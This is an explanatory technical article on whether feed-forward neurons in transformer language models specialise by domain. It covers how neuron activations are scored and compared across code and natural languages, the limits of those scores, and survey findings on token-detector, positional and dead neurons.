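# Do feed-forward neurons in language models specialise by domain? Key activations and the evidence from ablation

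## Feed-forward neurons and what it means for one to specialise

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Most are transformers, a design from 2017 that alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers (also called MLPs, for multilayer perceptrons) process each position separately. Each feed-forward layer contains a hidden layer of thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a single numerical value on a given piece of text, and anyone with the model's weights can record it.

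Some neurons are far more active on one kind of text, such as Python code or Chinese, than on others. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove a model's coding ability by deleting neurons of this kind. They chose coding as a harmless stand-in for skills that a developer might want to remove from a finished model. Whether such neurons belong to one domain, so that deleting them would remove that ability and little else, depends on what they compute and on what "belong to" means.

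### From tokens to the hidden layer

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The layers are grouped into blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. After the last block, a matrix converts the vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

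In its plain form, the feed-forward layer takes the vector x at one position, after a normalisation step, and computes

output = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

If x has d entries, W_in typically expands it to 4d entries. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each entry separately, and W_out projects the result back to d entries. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The b terms are constants that the model learns along with the matrices.

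Most current models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced to the transformer's feed-forward layer. Without the constants it reads

output = W_out · (σ(W_gate · x) ⊗ (W_up · x))

where ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The three matrices usually go by the names gate, up and down projection, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024); the down projection is W_out. To keep the number of parameters constant with three matrices where there had been two, Shazeer cut the hidden layer by a third, from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 in his test model. When σ is Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, the result is SwiGLU, which the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Shazeer had no theory of why gating helps and credited "divine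 benevolence".

In both versions the last step multiplies W_out by a vector of hidden values, and such a product is just a weighted sum of the columns of W_out:

output = Σ_i a_i · v_i + b_out

Here v_i is the column for neuron i, and a_i is the neuron's value on this token, called its key activation. In the plain layer, a_i = σ(k_i · x + b_i), where k_i is the i-th row of W_in. In the gated layer, a_i = σ(g_i · x) · (u_i · x), where g_i and u_i are the i-th rows of the gate and up matrices. So a neuron's direct contribution to the model is the fixed vector v_i multiplied by a_i, which varies with the text. Setting a_i to zero removes exactly one term from the sum.

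With ReLU, a_i is never negative, but in a gated layer the up factor can take either sign. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that the same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Positive and negative activations can then cancel, so a plain average over a dataset can be near zero even for a neuron that is constantly active.

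### The key-value reading

The sum above resembles a lookup table. The dot product k_i · x is large when x points in the direction of k_i, so the row k_i acts as a key that matches some pattern in the input. The vector v_i is the value that the layer returns in proportion to the match. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) had already noted the resemblance, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined what the keys match.

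Their model had 65,536 neurons, 4,096 in each of 16 layers, and was trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons per layer, ran every sentence of the training set through the model, and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each of the 160 neurons most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the retrieved texts fitted some pattern.

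In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Topics became more common from layer 10 up, and one neuron in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Geva and colleagues checked this on 1,600 further neurons by deleting the last token of each text that strongly activated them. This changed the activation less in the upper layers, which is consistent with those neurons depending less on the exact final word.

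The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each v_i by the output embedding matrix to rank the vocabulary, then compared the top-ranked token with the actual next token in the neuron's strongest example. Agreement was close to zero through layer 10 and then rose to 3.5%. This is well above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but the great majority of upper-layer values still did not match.

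This study is the usual starting point for claims about specialised neurons, but people often cite it for more than it shows. All the text was English Wikipedia, so the experiment could not have found a neuron for code or for Chinese. The annotators also read only the 25 inputs that activated each neuron most strongly. Geva and colleagues measured that a typical input gives a positive activation to between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, which over 100 million tokens means ten million or more positive activations for the average neuron. Those other activations also matter, because the layer's output is usually a blend of hundreds of terms. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top predicted token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons' values.

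The word "key" has more than one meaning in this literature. The feed-forward keys of Geva and colleagues are learned weights that stay the same for every input, and one neuron's activation can rise without forcing another's down. An attention key is a vector that the model computes afresh for every token and compares with a query from another position. Softmax then gives the positions a fixed total of weight, so more weight on one leaves less for the others. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "keys" for the feed-forward activations themselves.

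The term "mid layer" is also ambiguous. Pochinkov and Schoots use it for the hidden layer inside a feed-forward layer, so a model with 32 blocks has 32 mid layers, including one in the first block. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that "middle layers" include neurons dedicated to high-level features, where the phrase means blocks partway up the network.

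The gated product also has more than one name. Gerstner and Schütze call it the activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write of "pre-down projection" activations, where "pre" means before the down-projection matrix. Anyone who shortens this to "pre-activation" will record the wrong number, because that word ordinarily means the value before the nonlinearity, as it does in Pochinkov and Schoots. The key activation is the product of both factors, because that product multiplies the output vector.

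### Three measures of how well a model predicts

Showing that a model has lost an ability requires a measure of how well it performed before. One such measure is next-token accuracy (or top-1 accuracy), the share of positions at which the model gives the highest probability to the token that comes next.

Negative log-likelihood uses the probability p that the model gave the correct token. The loss at that position is −ln p, measured in nats, and the overall loss is the average over all positions. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

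Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The conversion matters when comparing papers, because adding a given number of nats to the loss always multiplies perplexity by the same factor. An increase of 0.69 nats doubles it, whatever the starting point. On held-out text, Shazeer's ReLU model reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 and his SwiGLU model 1.636, so the SwiGLU model's perplexity was about 4% lower (5.13 against 5.35).

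Removing neurons can affect a model's accuracy and perplexity by very different amounts. Suppose it lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to 0.4 and every other token stays below 0.4. The correct token is still the top prediction, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss at that position rises from 0.11 to 0.92 nats. If two tokens were nearly tied, a tiny change in their probabilities can flip the top prediction while barely changing the loss.

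### Selective, necessary, separable

The claim that a neuron "specialises in code" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

*Selectivity* for code means that a neuron is more active on code than on other text. This is a correlation, and it depends on which other text is used. A neuron that responds to semicolons will look like a code neuron when code is compared with novels, but much less like one when code is compared with legal contracts. Geva and colleagues' annotators described patterns such as a shared last word or a topic, whereas a domain is a whole dataset, in which thousands of such patterns are more or less common than in other text.

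A neuron is *necessary* for code if removing it lowers the model's performance on code. Researchers test this by ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with zero or some other uninformative value.

*Separability* is how far performance on the data to be forgotten (the forget set) can drop before performance on the data to be preserved (the retain set) also drops. It is a matter of degree and usually makes sense only for a set of neurons.

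A neuron can be selective for a domain without being necessary to the model's performance there. In an invented example, a neuron has an average activation of 3.0 on Python and 0.03 on English prose, and its output vector raises the logit of the indentation that follows a colon at the end of a line. It is a hundred times more active on Python, so by any measure of activity it is a Python neuron. But two other neurons raise the same logit, and the token has a probability of 0.98 even without this neuron's contribution. Setting its activation to zero therefore leaves accuracy on Python unchanged.

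Redundancy of this sort is plausible. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculate their scores after each round of deletions, partly because they note from earlier work that when one part of a model is removed, a backup often takes over its task. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites a case from real models, in which Le and Li intervened directly on neurons chosen for their activity on a particular language and found that they scored near zero on a measure of language-specific effect.

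A neuron can also be necessary for a domain without being separable. Suppose a neuron tracks whether a bracket is still open. Removing it would badly damage the model's performance on code, but also on bibliographies and chemical names. If the neuron is about equally active on all text, it isn't selective either. A survey of activations would then miss it, but an ablation would reveal it. This is one argument for ranking neurons by an estimate of their causal effect, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

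### Why neurons might specialise, and why they might not

There is a reason to look at individual neurons at all, and it lies in the nonlinearity. In the residual stream, the individual coordinates have no special standing in theory. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. (In practice they are not quite arbitrary: Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally blame the optimiser used in training.)

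In the hidden layer, rotating the activations before ReLU and undoing the rotation afterwards can change the result. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes that matter in this way a privileged basis, and argue that such a basis encourages features to line up with neurons during training. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. When a feature has a neuron to itself, other features can't push that neuron over its threshold.

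Some evidence suggests that training responds to the incentive. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) compares the MLP neurons it studied with a baseline that keeps the size of each neuron's weights but randomises their directions within blocks of the input. At most about one in four million active baseline neurons met the main threshold for specialisation, and the rates among trained neurons were far higher. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in a language model.

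Despite this incentive, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can use those directions to represent more features, with some interference between them.

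Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, a neighbour appears to be on at about 0.31, and the network has to filter that out. This interference almost never does any harm if the features are sparse enough. Two unrelated features that each occur on one token in a thousand coincide on only one in a million.

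It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues acknowledge. Neurons can also become polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random initialisation can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features, so a wider hidden layer may not solve the problem.

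The toy model implies that features specific to different domains are well suited to sharing a neuron, because sharing does the least harm when features are rare and don't occur together. Python indentation and drug names, for example, are both rare in general text and hardly ever appear in the same passage, so a network loses little by representing both with the same neuron. That neuron would seem to respond only to code in any comparison that left out medicine.

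## Scoring a neuron's domain preference from its activations

A neuron's activation is computed anew for every token, so judging whether it prefers a domain such as code requires summarising a very large number of values. Researchers first reduce the neuron's activations on each domain to a single number, then compare those numbers across domains. Reasonable scores that differ in either step can select different neurons from the same recordings.

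### Summarising the activations on one domain

In a gated layer, *Prox* (2026) gives separate symbols to the up value u_i · x, the gate output σ(g_i · x), and their product, the key activation. *SelectInfer* (2026) sums the absolute value of the key activation over all tokens, and *Decodable But Not Detachable* averages it. Taking the absolute value keeps positive and negative activations from cancelling.

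Pochinkov and Schoots define four summaries. If z_t is the neuron's activation on token t, and the dataset has T tokens, they are:

- activation frequency: (number of tokens with z_t > 0) / T
- mean absolute value: (1/T) Σ |z_t|
- root mean square: √((1/T) Σ z_t²)
- standard deviation: √((1/T) Σ (z_t − m)²), where m is the plain mean of z_t

Activation frequency, mean absolute value and root mean square all measure how activations depart from zero, because they are based on the idea that zero is a neuron's default value and carries no information. Activation frequency counts the departures and assumes that their size doesn't matter. The mean absolute value weights them by size, so one activation of 10 counts as much as ten activations of 1. The root mean square gives extra weight to large values. The standard deviation measures departures from the neuron's own mean, on the assumption that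 a neuron with a constant value gives the rest of the model no information. This assumption is reasonable in information theory, but deleting such a neuron can still do harm, because the later layers were trained with its constant contribution in place.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.1 on every token, and another has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. Both have a mean absolute activation of 0.1. The first scores higher on activation frequency (100% against 1%), but the second scores higher on root mean square (1 against 0.1) and standard deviation (about 1 against 0).

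Pochinkov and Schoots used the mean absolute value for most of their pruning because it performed most reliably. They also considered the KL divergence, which measures how much a neuron's whole distribution of activations differs between two datasets. But it doesn't show on which dataset the neuron is more active, and it is hard to estimate for irregular distributions.

### Comparing domains

For unlearning, Pochinkov and Schoots divide a neuron's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set:

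score = I(forget) / (I(retain) + ε)

Here I is any of the four summaries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Using the ratio means assuming that relative activity is what counts, so a neuron that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 scores the same as one that goes from 1 to 10 (if ε is negligible).

*Decodable But Not Detachable* compares more than two domains at once. If M_d is a neuron's mean absolute activation on domain d, its domain share is

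share_d = M_d / (sum of M over all K domains)

again with a tiny constant in the denominator. A neuron with no preference has a share of 1/K everywhere, and a neuron active on only one domain has a share of 1 there. A maximum share above 0.60 counts as a strong preference. To choose neurons for deletion, the same paper ranks them by excess share, which is share_d − 1/K. Since 1/K is the same for every neuron, this gives the same order as the share itself. With only two domains, the share is r/(1 + r), where r is the ratio between them, so ranking by share and ranking by ratio also give the same order. They can disagree once there is a third domain.

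Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, score a neuron by a difference instead of a ratio. They average its absolute activation over each prompt, subtract the mean for "distractor" prompts from the mean for target-task prompts, and divide the result by the standard deviation over all prompts. A neuron scores highly if its average activity separates the two groups of prompts cleanly, however high or low that activity is overall.

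Studies of languages often use language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. For each neuron and each language k, they measure p_k, the fraction of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. In a gated model they apply this test to the gate output alone. They then divide each p_k by the sum over all languages to get q_k, and compute

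LAPE = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k

This is the entropy of the q values. It is 0 if the neuron is active on only one language and ln K if it is equally active on all K. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They assign a neuron to language k only if p_k exceeds the 95th percentile of all the activation probabilities in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B this threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language.

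LAPE is based on the assumption that how often a neuron is active matters, but how strongly it activates does not. Tang and colleagues also tested LAVE, a variant that uses mean activation values instead of activation probabilities.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its LAPE is low enough. For instance, a neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in each of two languages and never in two others has a LAPE of ln 2, or about 0.69. A neuron with three quarters of its activity in one language can have a higher LAPE, and so rank as less specific.

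### Two neurons and their scores

Suppose an invented neuron, A, has mean absolute activations of 0.30 on code, 0.02 on English, and 0.04 on both Spanish and Chinese. A second invented neuron, B, has 3.0 on code and 1.5 on each of the other three domains.

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | Better "code neuron" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation on code | 0.30 | 3.0 | B |
| Code-to-English ratio | 15 | 2 | A |
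| Code share | 0.75 | 0.40 | A |
| Entropy of the four shares (lower is more specific) | 0.83 | 1.33 | A |
| Rise from English to code | 0.28 | 1.5 | B |

With a threshold of 0.60 on the share, A counts as a code neuron and B doesn't. But B's activation rises more than five times as much as A's when the text changes from English to code.

Siam and colleagues' standardised difference could be higher for either neuron, depending on how much the activations vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose there are equally many code and English prompts, and A's prompt averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each domain. A then scores 1.63. If B's standard deviation within each domain is 0.5, B scores 1.66, almost the same as A. If it is 2.0, B scores 0.70.

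LAPE is calculated from activation frequencies, which can't be worked out from the averages. Suppose A's gate output is positive on 30% of code tokens and on 2%, 4% and 4% of tokens in the other domains, while B's is positive on 90% of tokens in every domain. LAPE would probably select neither neuron. A's entropy is fairly low at 0.83, but its highest frequency, 30%, is well below a threshold near 50%. B easily passes the threshold, but its entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four domains.

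None of these scores includes the output vector v_i, although the neuron's contribution to the residual stream is a_i · v_i. If both output vectors have length 1, the average size of the contribution rises on code by 0.28 for A and 1.5 for B. If A's vector has length 2 and B's has length 0.2, the rises are 0.56 for A and 0.30 for B, so A has the larger rise.

The raw size of an activation is partly arbitrary. In a gated layer, multiplying a neuron's row u_i by ten and dividing its output vector v_i by ten makes every key activation of that neuron ten times larger but leaves the model's output unchanged. The ratio (apart from ε), the share and the standardised difference have the advantage of not changing under this rescaling. The plain rise in activation does change, so B's larger rise means little until one multiplies it by the length of v_i.

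Even the length-adjusted rise in activation measures only the size of a neuron's contribution. A long vector may point in a direction that hardly affects the model's answer, so some researchers use gradients to estimate the neuron's effect on the answer.

### Rare neurons and the cost of filtering them out

A ratio can be large simply because its denominator is tiny. A neuron with a mean absolute activation of 0.0003 on code and 0.00001 on English has a ratio of 30, twice that of neuron A, though deleting it would usually have almost no effect. The constant ε can prevent this, but only if it is large enough. With ε = 0.01, the tiny neuron's score drops to 0.03 and A's to 10. ε therefore acts as an implicit threshold on activity, and its value can determine which neurons rank highest.

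Neurons that are rarely active also make the scores noisy. Pochinkov and Schoots estimated importance from samples of 100,000 tokens. Consider a ReLU neuron that is active on one token in 50,000, whatever the domain. It will be active about twice in each sample on average, but if the activations are independent, about one such neuron in nine will by chance be active in the code sample but not the English one. Its ratio then depends entirely on ε, even though it has no preference. Pochinkov and Schoots tried sample sizes from 1,000 to a million and found that larger samples made the pruning more targeted.

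LAPE's activity threshold removes these neurons, and it also removes every neuron that responds strongly to something specific but rare, such as a keyword that makes up 3% of the tokens in a language. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied LAPE to eleven programming languages and English and warn that it depends heavily on its settings. The 95th percentile corresponded to an activation probability of 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B. The default settings also selected a different number of neurons for each language, which made the languages hard to compare, so they used the same number for each, around 400. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) keeps the 95th-percentile filters but varies the fraction of neurons it selects from 1% to 5%.

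### What "active" means without ReLU

Activation frequency is easiest to interpret with ReLU, because an inactive neuron's value is exactly zero. GELU, the nonlinearity in four of the five main model families that Pochinkov and Schoots pruned, turns negative inputs into small negative numbers, down to about −0.17. A count of positive values would treat 0.001 as active and −0.17 as inactive, although the second contributes far more.

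Gated layers make this worse, because the key activation can be large and negative. A neuron with a large activation of random sign on every token counts as active on only 50% of them. Tang and colleagues avoid this by testing only the gate output, but then the up value has no influence on the score. Suppose the gate output is 2.0 and the up value is 0.01 on one token, so the key activation is 0.02. On another token, the gate output is −0.2 and the up value is −5, so the key activation is 1.0. LAPE counts the neuron as active on the first token and inactive on the second.

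*On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) describes LAPE as testing the output of "the SwiGLU activation function", but its formula uses the gate branch, before the multiplication. A reader who relied on the wording alone might well test the sign of the product instead.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that a threshold of zero overlooks informative negative activations. They propose counting how often a neuron's activation exceeds the 90th percentile of the activation distribution. Their formula, as printed, takes this percentile from the same neuron in the same language. Every neuron would then exceed it about 10% of the time, so the score could not rank neurons. Their text refers to the "overall" distribution, which is presumably what they used. They found that the neurons selected by this score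 and by LAPE overlap little, which is worrying because both methods are meant to find language-specific neurons.

Absolute values have the opposite weakness, because they discard the sign. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) keeps only neurons whose average activation is positive on correct reasoning and negative on incorrect reasoning, or the reverse. If a neuron's activation is always +0.5 on correct reasoning and −0.5 on incorrect reasoning, its mean absolute activation is the same for both, so its share and ratio would show no preference.

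### Neurons that are always on, and tokens that are everywhere

A few neurons have enormous activations on all text. One might have a mean of 200 on code and 190 on each of the other three domains. Its code share would be 0.26, barely above the neutral 0.25, but its rise of 10 would be far larger than B's. Any method that ranks neurons by raw differences will pick it, and removing it may damage performance on every domain. In LLaMA 2 7B, Pochinkov and Schoots saw perplexity jump above 100,000 after two small rounds of pruning that included feed-forward neurons. They suspect they had deleted large-activation neurons that interact with layer normalisation.

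*Decodable But Not Detachable* first excludes the 0.1% of neurons with the highest mean activation across domains. Ranking by share would rarely select these neurons anyway, so the exclusion matters more for the control condition, which deletes random neurons. Mistral-7B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so 0.1% is about 459, and a random 2% sample would otherwise include about nine of them. If deleting those nine seriously damaged the model, the control would look worse, and the effect of deleting the domain's own neurons would look smaller than it is.

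A neuron's average activation can come almost entirely from a few very common tokens. The 50 most common tokens that Pochinkov and Schoots list for Python include line breaks, brackets, " self", " import" and "License". In general text, " the", " of" and " and" are near the top. Neuron A's mean of 0.30 on code could come from an activation of 0.30 on every token, or from an activation of 6.0 on a single token that makes up 5% of the text. In the second case, A may only detect " self". Similarly, script alone could separate Chinese from Spanish. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title.

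*TopK Language Models* (2025) uses token entropy as one check. The measure adds up a neuron's activation separately for each token in the vocabulary, turns the totals into proportions and computes their entropy. A low value means most of the activity comes from a few tokens. The totals depend on how common each token is, so a neuron with the same activation on every token gets the entropy of the text's token distribution instead of the maximum. The proportions also make sense only if the activations aren't negative, so in a gated layer one would first have to take absolute values.

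### The other domains in the comparison

Every comparative score depends on which domains are compared, so it can change even when the neuron does not. Neuron A's code share is 0.94 when code is compared with English alone, and 0.75 when Spanish and Chinese are added. Adding mathematics as a fifth domain, with a mean activation of 0.30, lowers the share to 0.43, below the 0.60 threshold.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that LAPE is relative in this way and gives no absolute threshold for a single language. Mondal and colleagues' percentile score measures activity in one language without comparing it to the others, so it doesn't depend on the set of languages, but a highly active neuron can qualify for all of them. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses a simpler baseline that also makes no comparison between languages. It accepts any neuron whose activation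 stays above zero throughout a language's sentences, and the resulting sets are large and overlap across languages.

Closely related domains are particularly hard to separate. Kargaran and colleagues had trouble finding neurons specific to C# or Java, whose internal representations resemble those of several other programming languages. Siam and colleagues deliberately left code out of the distractors for their mathematics models, and mathematics out of those for their code models, reasoning that the two skills share structure. This is sensible for their purpose, compressing a model, but it means that a high score doesn't distinguish a mathematics neuron from one that mathematics and code share.

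Contamination of the retain set has a similar effect. Pochinkov and Schoots used the Pile, a large collection of general text, as a retain set. About 10% of it is code, so they filtered out text from GitHub. Without the filter, a neuron like A would have a retain-set mean of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048 if the rest of the text resembled English, and its ratio would fall from 15 to 6.25. Even a neuron that responded only to code could not score above 10 against the unfiltered text.

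### Overlap between the selected sets

Once each domain has a set of top-scoring neurons, the natural next step is to see how many neurons the sets share. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The Jaccard similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no neurons in common. If two random sets each contain a fraction ρ of all the neurons, they share about ρ² of them, and their union contains about 2ρ − ρ². The expected similarity is therefore about ρ/(2 − ρ). For two unrelated sets that each contain 2% of the neurons, this is 0.02/1.98, or roughly 0.01.

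The Jaccard expected by chance is far lower for three sets than for two. *RACE* (2026) ranks neurons separately on reasoning, code generation and general text, takes the top 1% for each, and finds a Jaccard of 0.085 across all three sets for MLP neurons. Three random 1% sets would have an expected Jaccard of about 0.00003. The MLP neurons that matter most for the three domains therefore overlap thousands of times more than chance, although over 90% of the selected neurons are missing from at least one set.

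*Decodable But Not Detachable* instead ranks neurons by share and finds almost no overlap between domains. Across three models, the highest Jaccard index between any two of the top-2% sets for English, code, Spanish and Chinese was 0.0029, and most were below 0.001. The paper presents this as part of its evidence that languages have dedicated neurons.

Small overlap between the domains' neuron sets is weak evidence of specialisation, because ranking neurons by share almost guarantees it. A neuron's shares across domains add up to 1, so a high share for code leaves less for everything else. Two shares can't both exceed 0.5, and even with lower cut-offs, a neuron must be high on two domains and low on all the rest to enter both sets.

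The top-2% sets for different domains can overlap less than random sets even if there is no specialisation. Suppose that every neuron is equally active on all four domains, and the measured averages differ only through small, independent random errors. A neuron whose code average is high by luck will tend to have low shares for the other domains. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large for each domain, the expected Jaccard index between two top-2% sets is about 0.0006, a sixteenth of the chance level for random sets.

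In a real example, the same paper also scored neurons on four groups of academic subjects. No neuron reached a share of 0.60, and the 99th percentile of the maximum share was at most 0.388. Yet for five of the six pairs of groups, the top-2% sets were just as disjoint as those for languages, with Jaccard values between 0.0000 and 0.0015. The exception was biomedicine and elementary science, which share biological content and had values of 0.012 to 0.016. Overlap was therefore near zero both where neurons had strong preferences and where they didn't, so it can't distinguish the two cases. The distribution of the shares and the damage from deleting the neurons are more informative.

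LAPE can assign a neuron to several languages, so the overlaps are more informative. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons identified for Chinese and Japanese were common to both, and they attribute this to shared characters. If this means a quarter of each set, the Jaccard index is about 0.14, far above chance.

A better baseline is the overlap between two sets of neurons selected for the same domain from different data. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) makes this comparison in six models whose feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks, only some of which process each token. It selects the top neurons within each layer and allows a neuron to belong to several domains. At a selection rate of 6.25%, overlap was 58–74% within a domain and 15–24% across domains. The within-domain figure was higher in all 24 combinations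 of model and selection rate. This is much better evidence of a domain preference than disjointness, because it shows that the selection is repeatable and that the domain affects it.

The same study compared neurons selected from multiple-choice questions with neurons selected from free-form generation on the same content or in the same language. The two sets overlapped by only 35% on average, so the format of the text strongly affects which neurons are selected for a domain. *Decodable But Not Detachable* reports a related problem from a pilot experiment. With full multiple-choice prompts, the model's internal state at the last token grouped questions by the answer letter it was about to predict rather than by subject, so later recordings used only the question text.

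## What surveys of activations across kinds of text find

A neuron can be more active on code than on novels for different reasons, so a high score for code doesn't reveal what the neuron responds to. It might detect a token that is common in programs, such as an opening bracket. It might detect a context, and stay active on nearly every token of a program. Or it might take part in an operation that programming requires, such as tracking whether a bracket is still open.

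The way to tell them apart is to record the neuron at positions where the three explanations make different predictions:

| Position in the text | Neuron detects "(" | Neuron detects programs | Neuron tracks open brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(" in a Python program | active | active | active |
| "(" in a novel | active | inactive | active |
| a word inside brackets in a novel | inactive | inactive | active |
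| a variable name outside brackets in Python | inactive | active | inactive |

An average over a whole dataset mixes all these positions together. But if the recordings keep track of the tokens, one can split the difference between two domains into two parts. Let p_code(t) be the fraction of code tokens that are the token t, and m_code(t) the neuron's mean activation on t in code, with p_prose(t) and m_prose(t) defined likewise. The difference between the neuron's averages on code and prose is then

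Σ_t p_code(t) · [m_code(t) − m_prose(t)] + Σ_t [p_code(t) − p_prose(t)] · m_prose(t)

The first sum comes from the neuron responding differently to the same token in the two domains, and the second from tokens occurring at different frequencies in them. Neuron A, from the invented example above, had a mean absolute activation of 0.30 on code and 0.02 on English. If it activates at 6.0 on " self" everywhere and at zero on all other tokens, and " self" makes up 5% of code and 0.33% of English, the whole difference of 0.28 is in the second sum. If instead it activates at 0.30 on every code token and 0.02 on every English token, the whole difference is in the first sum.

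Tokens that never occur in prose have no m_prose(t), so one has to leave them out or insert them into prose by hand. A large first sum also doesn't show whether a neuron responds to a context or to an operation. Telling the two apart requires examples of the operation outside programs, such as the brackets in a novel.

### Tokens, positions and dead neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) surveyed Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded only whether each neuron was active, which is clear-cut in OPT because it uses ReLU as its nonlinearity.

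In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active over more than 20 million tokens from nine sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit, code, legal texts and medical abstracts. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. A neuron can therefore look dead because the survey left out its domain.

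They looked for token detectors among the active neurons in the lower half of each network. A neuron qualified if, for some set of at most five tokens, it was active at least 95% of the time that one of them appeared, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The 66B model had 5,351 such neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The detectors in each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but these were mostly different from layer to layer and totalled over 10,000. Results for two- and three-token sequences were similar.

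The "school" neuron would look like an education neuron in any comparison of average activations, but its output is specific to that word. It promotes tokens that could plausibly come next, such as "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses "school" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors had output vectors that pointed away from the tokens that triggered them.

Other neurons responded to a token's position, largely regardless of the text. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron was active, using 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia, mathematics and code. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten neurons together covered the full range of positions. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had no neurons that switched on and off in this regular way, but they still had some whose activity depended strongly on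 position. Positional neurons occurred throughout the network, and their number rose and fell once in the first third of the layers and again in the rest.

A positional neuron can easily look like a domain neuron if texts in the domains differ in length. A neuron that is active only on the first 200 tokens of any text would be active on 100% of the tokens in 200-token code snippets, but only 10% of those in 2,000-token articles. Its share of activity on code would be 0.91, well above the earlier threshold of 0.60. Cutting all the texts to the same length would remove the difference.

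These results don't necessarily hold for other architectures, or even for every OPT model. The 350M model had no dead neurons, and its neurons were far less specialised, probably because it applies normalisation after each layer instead of before it.

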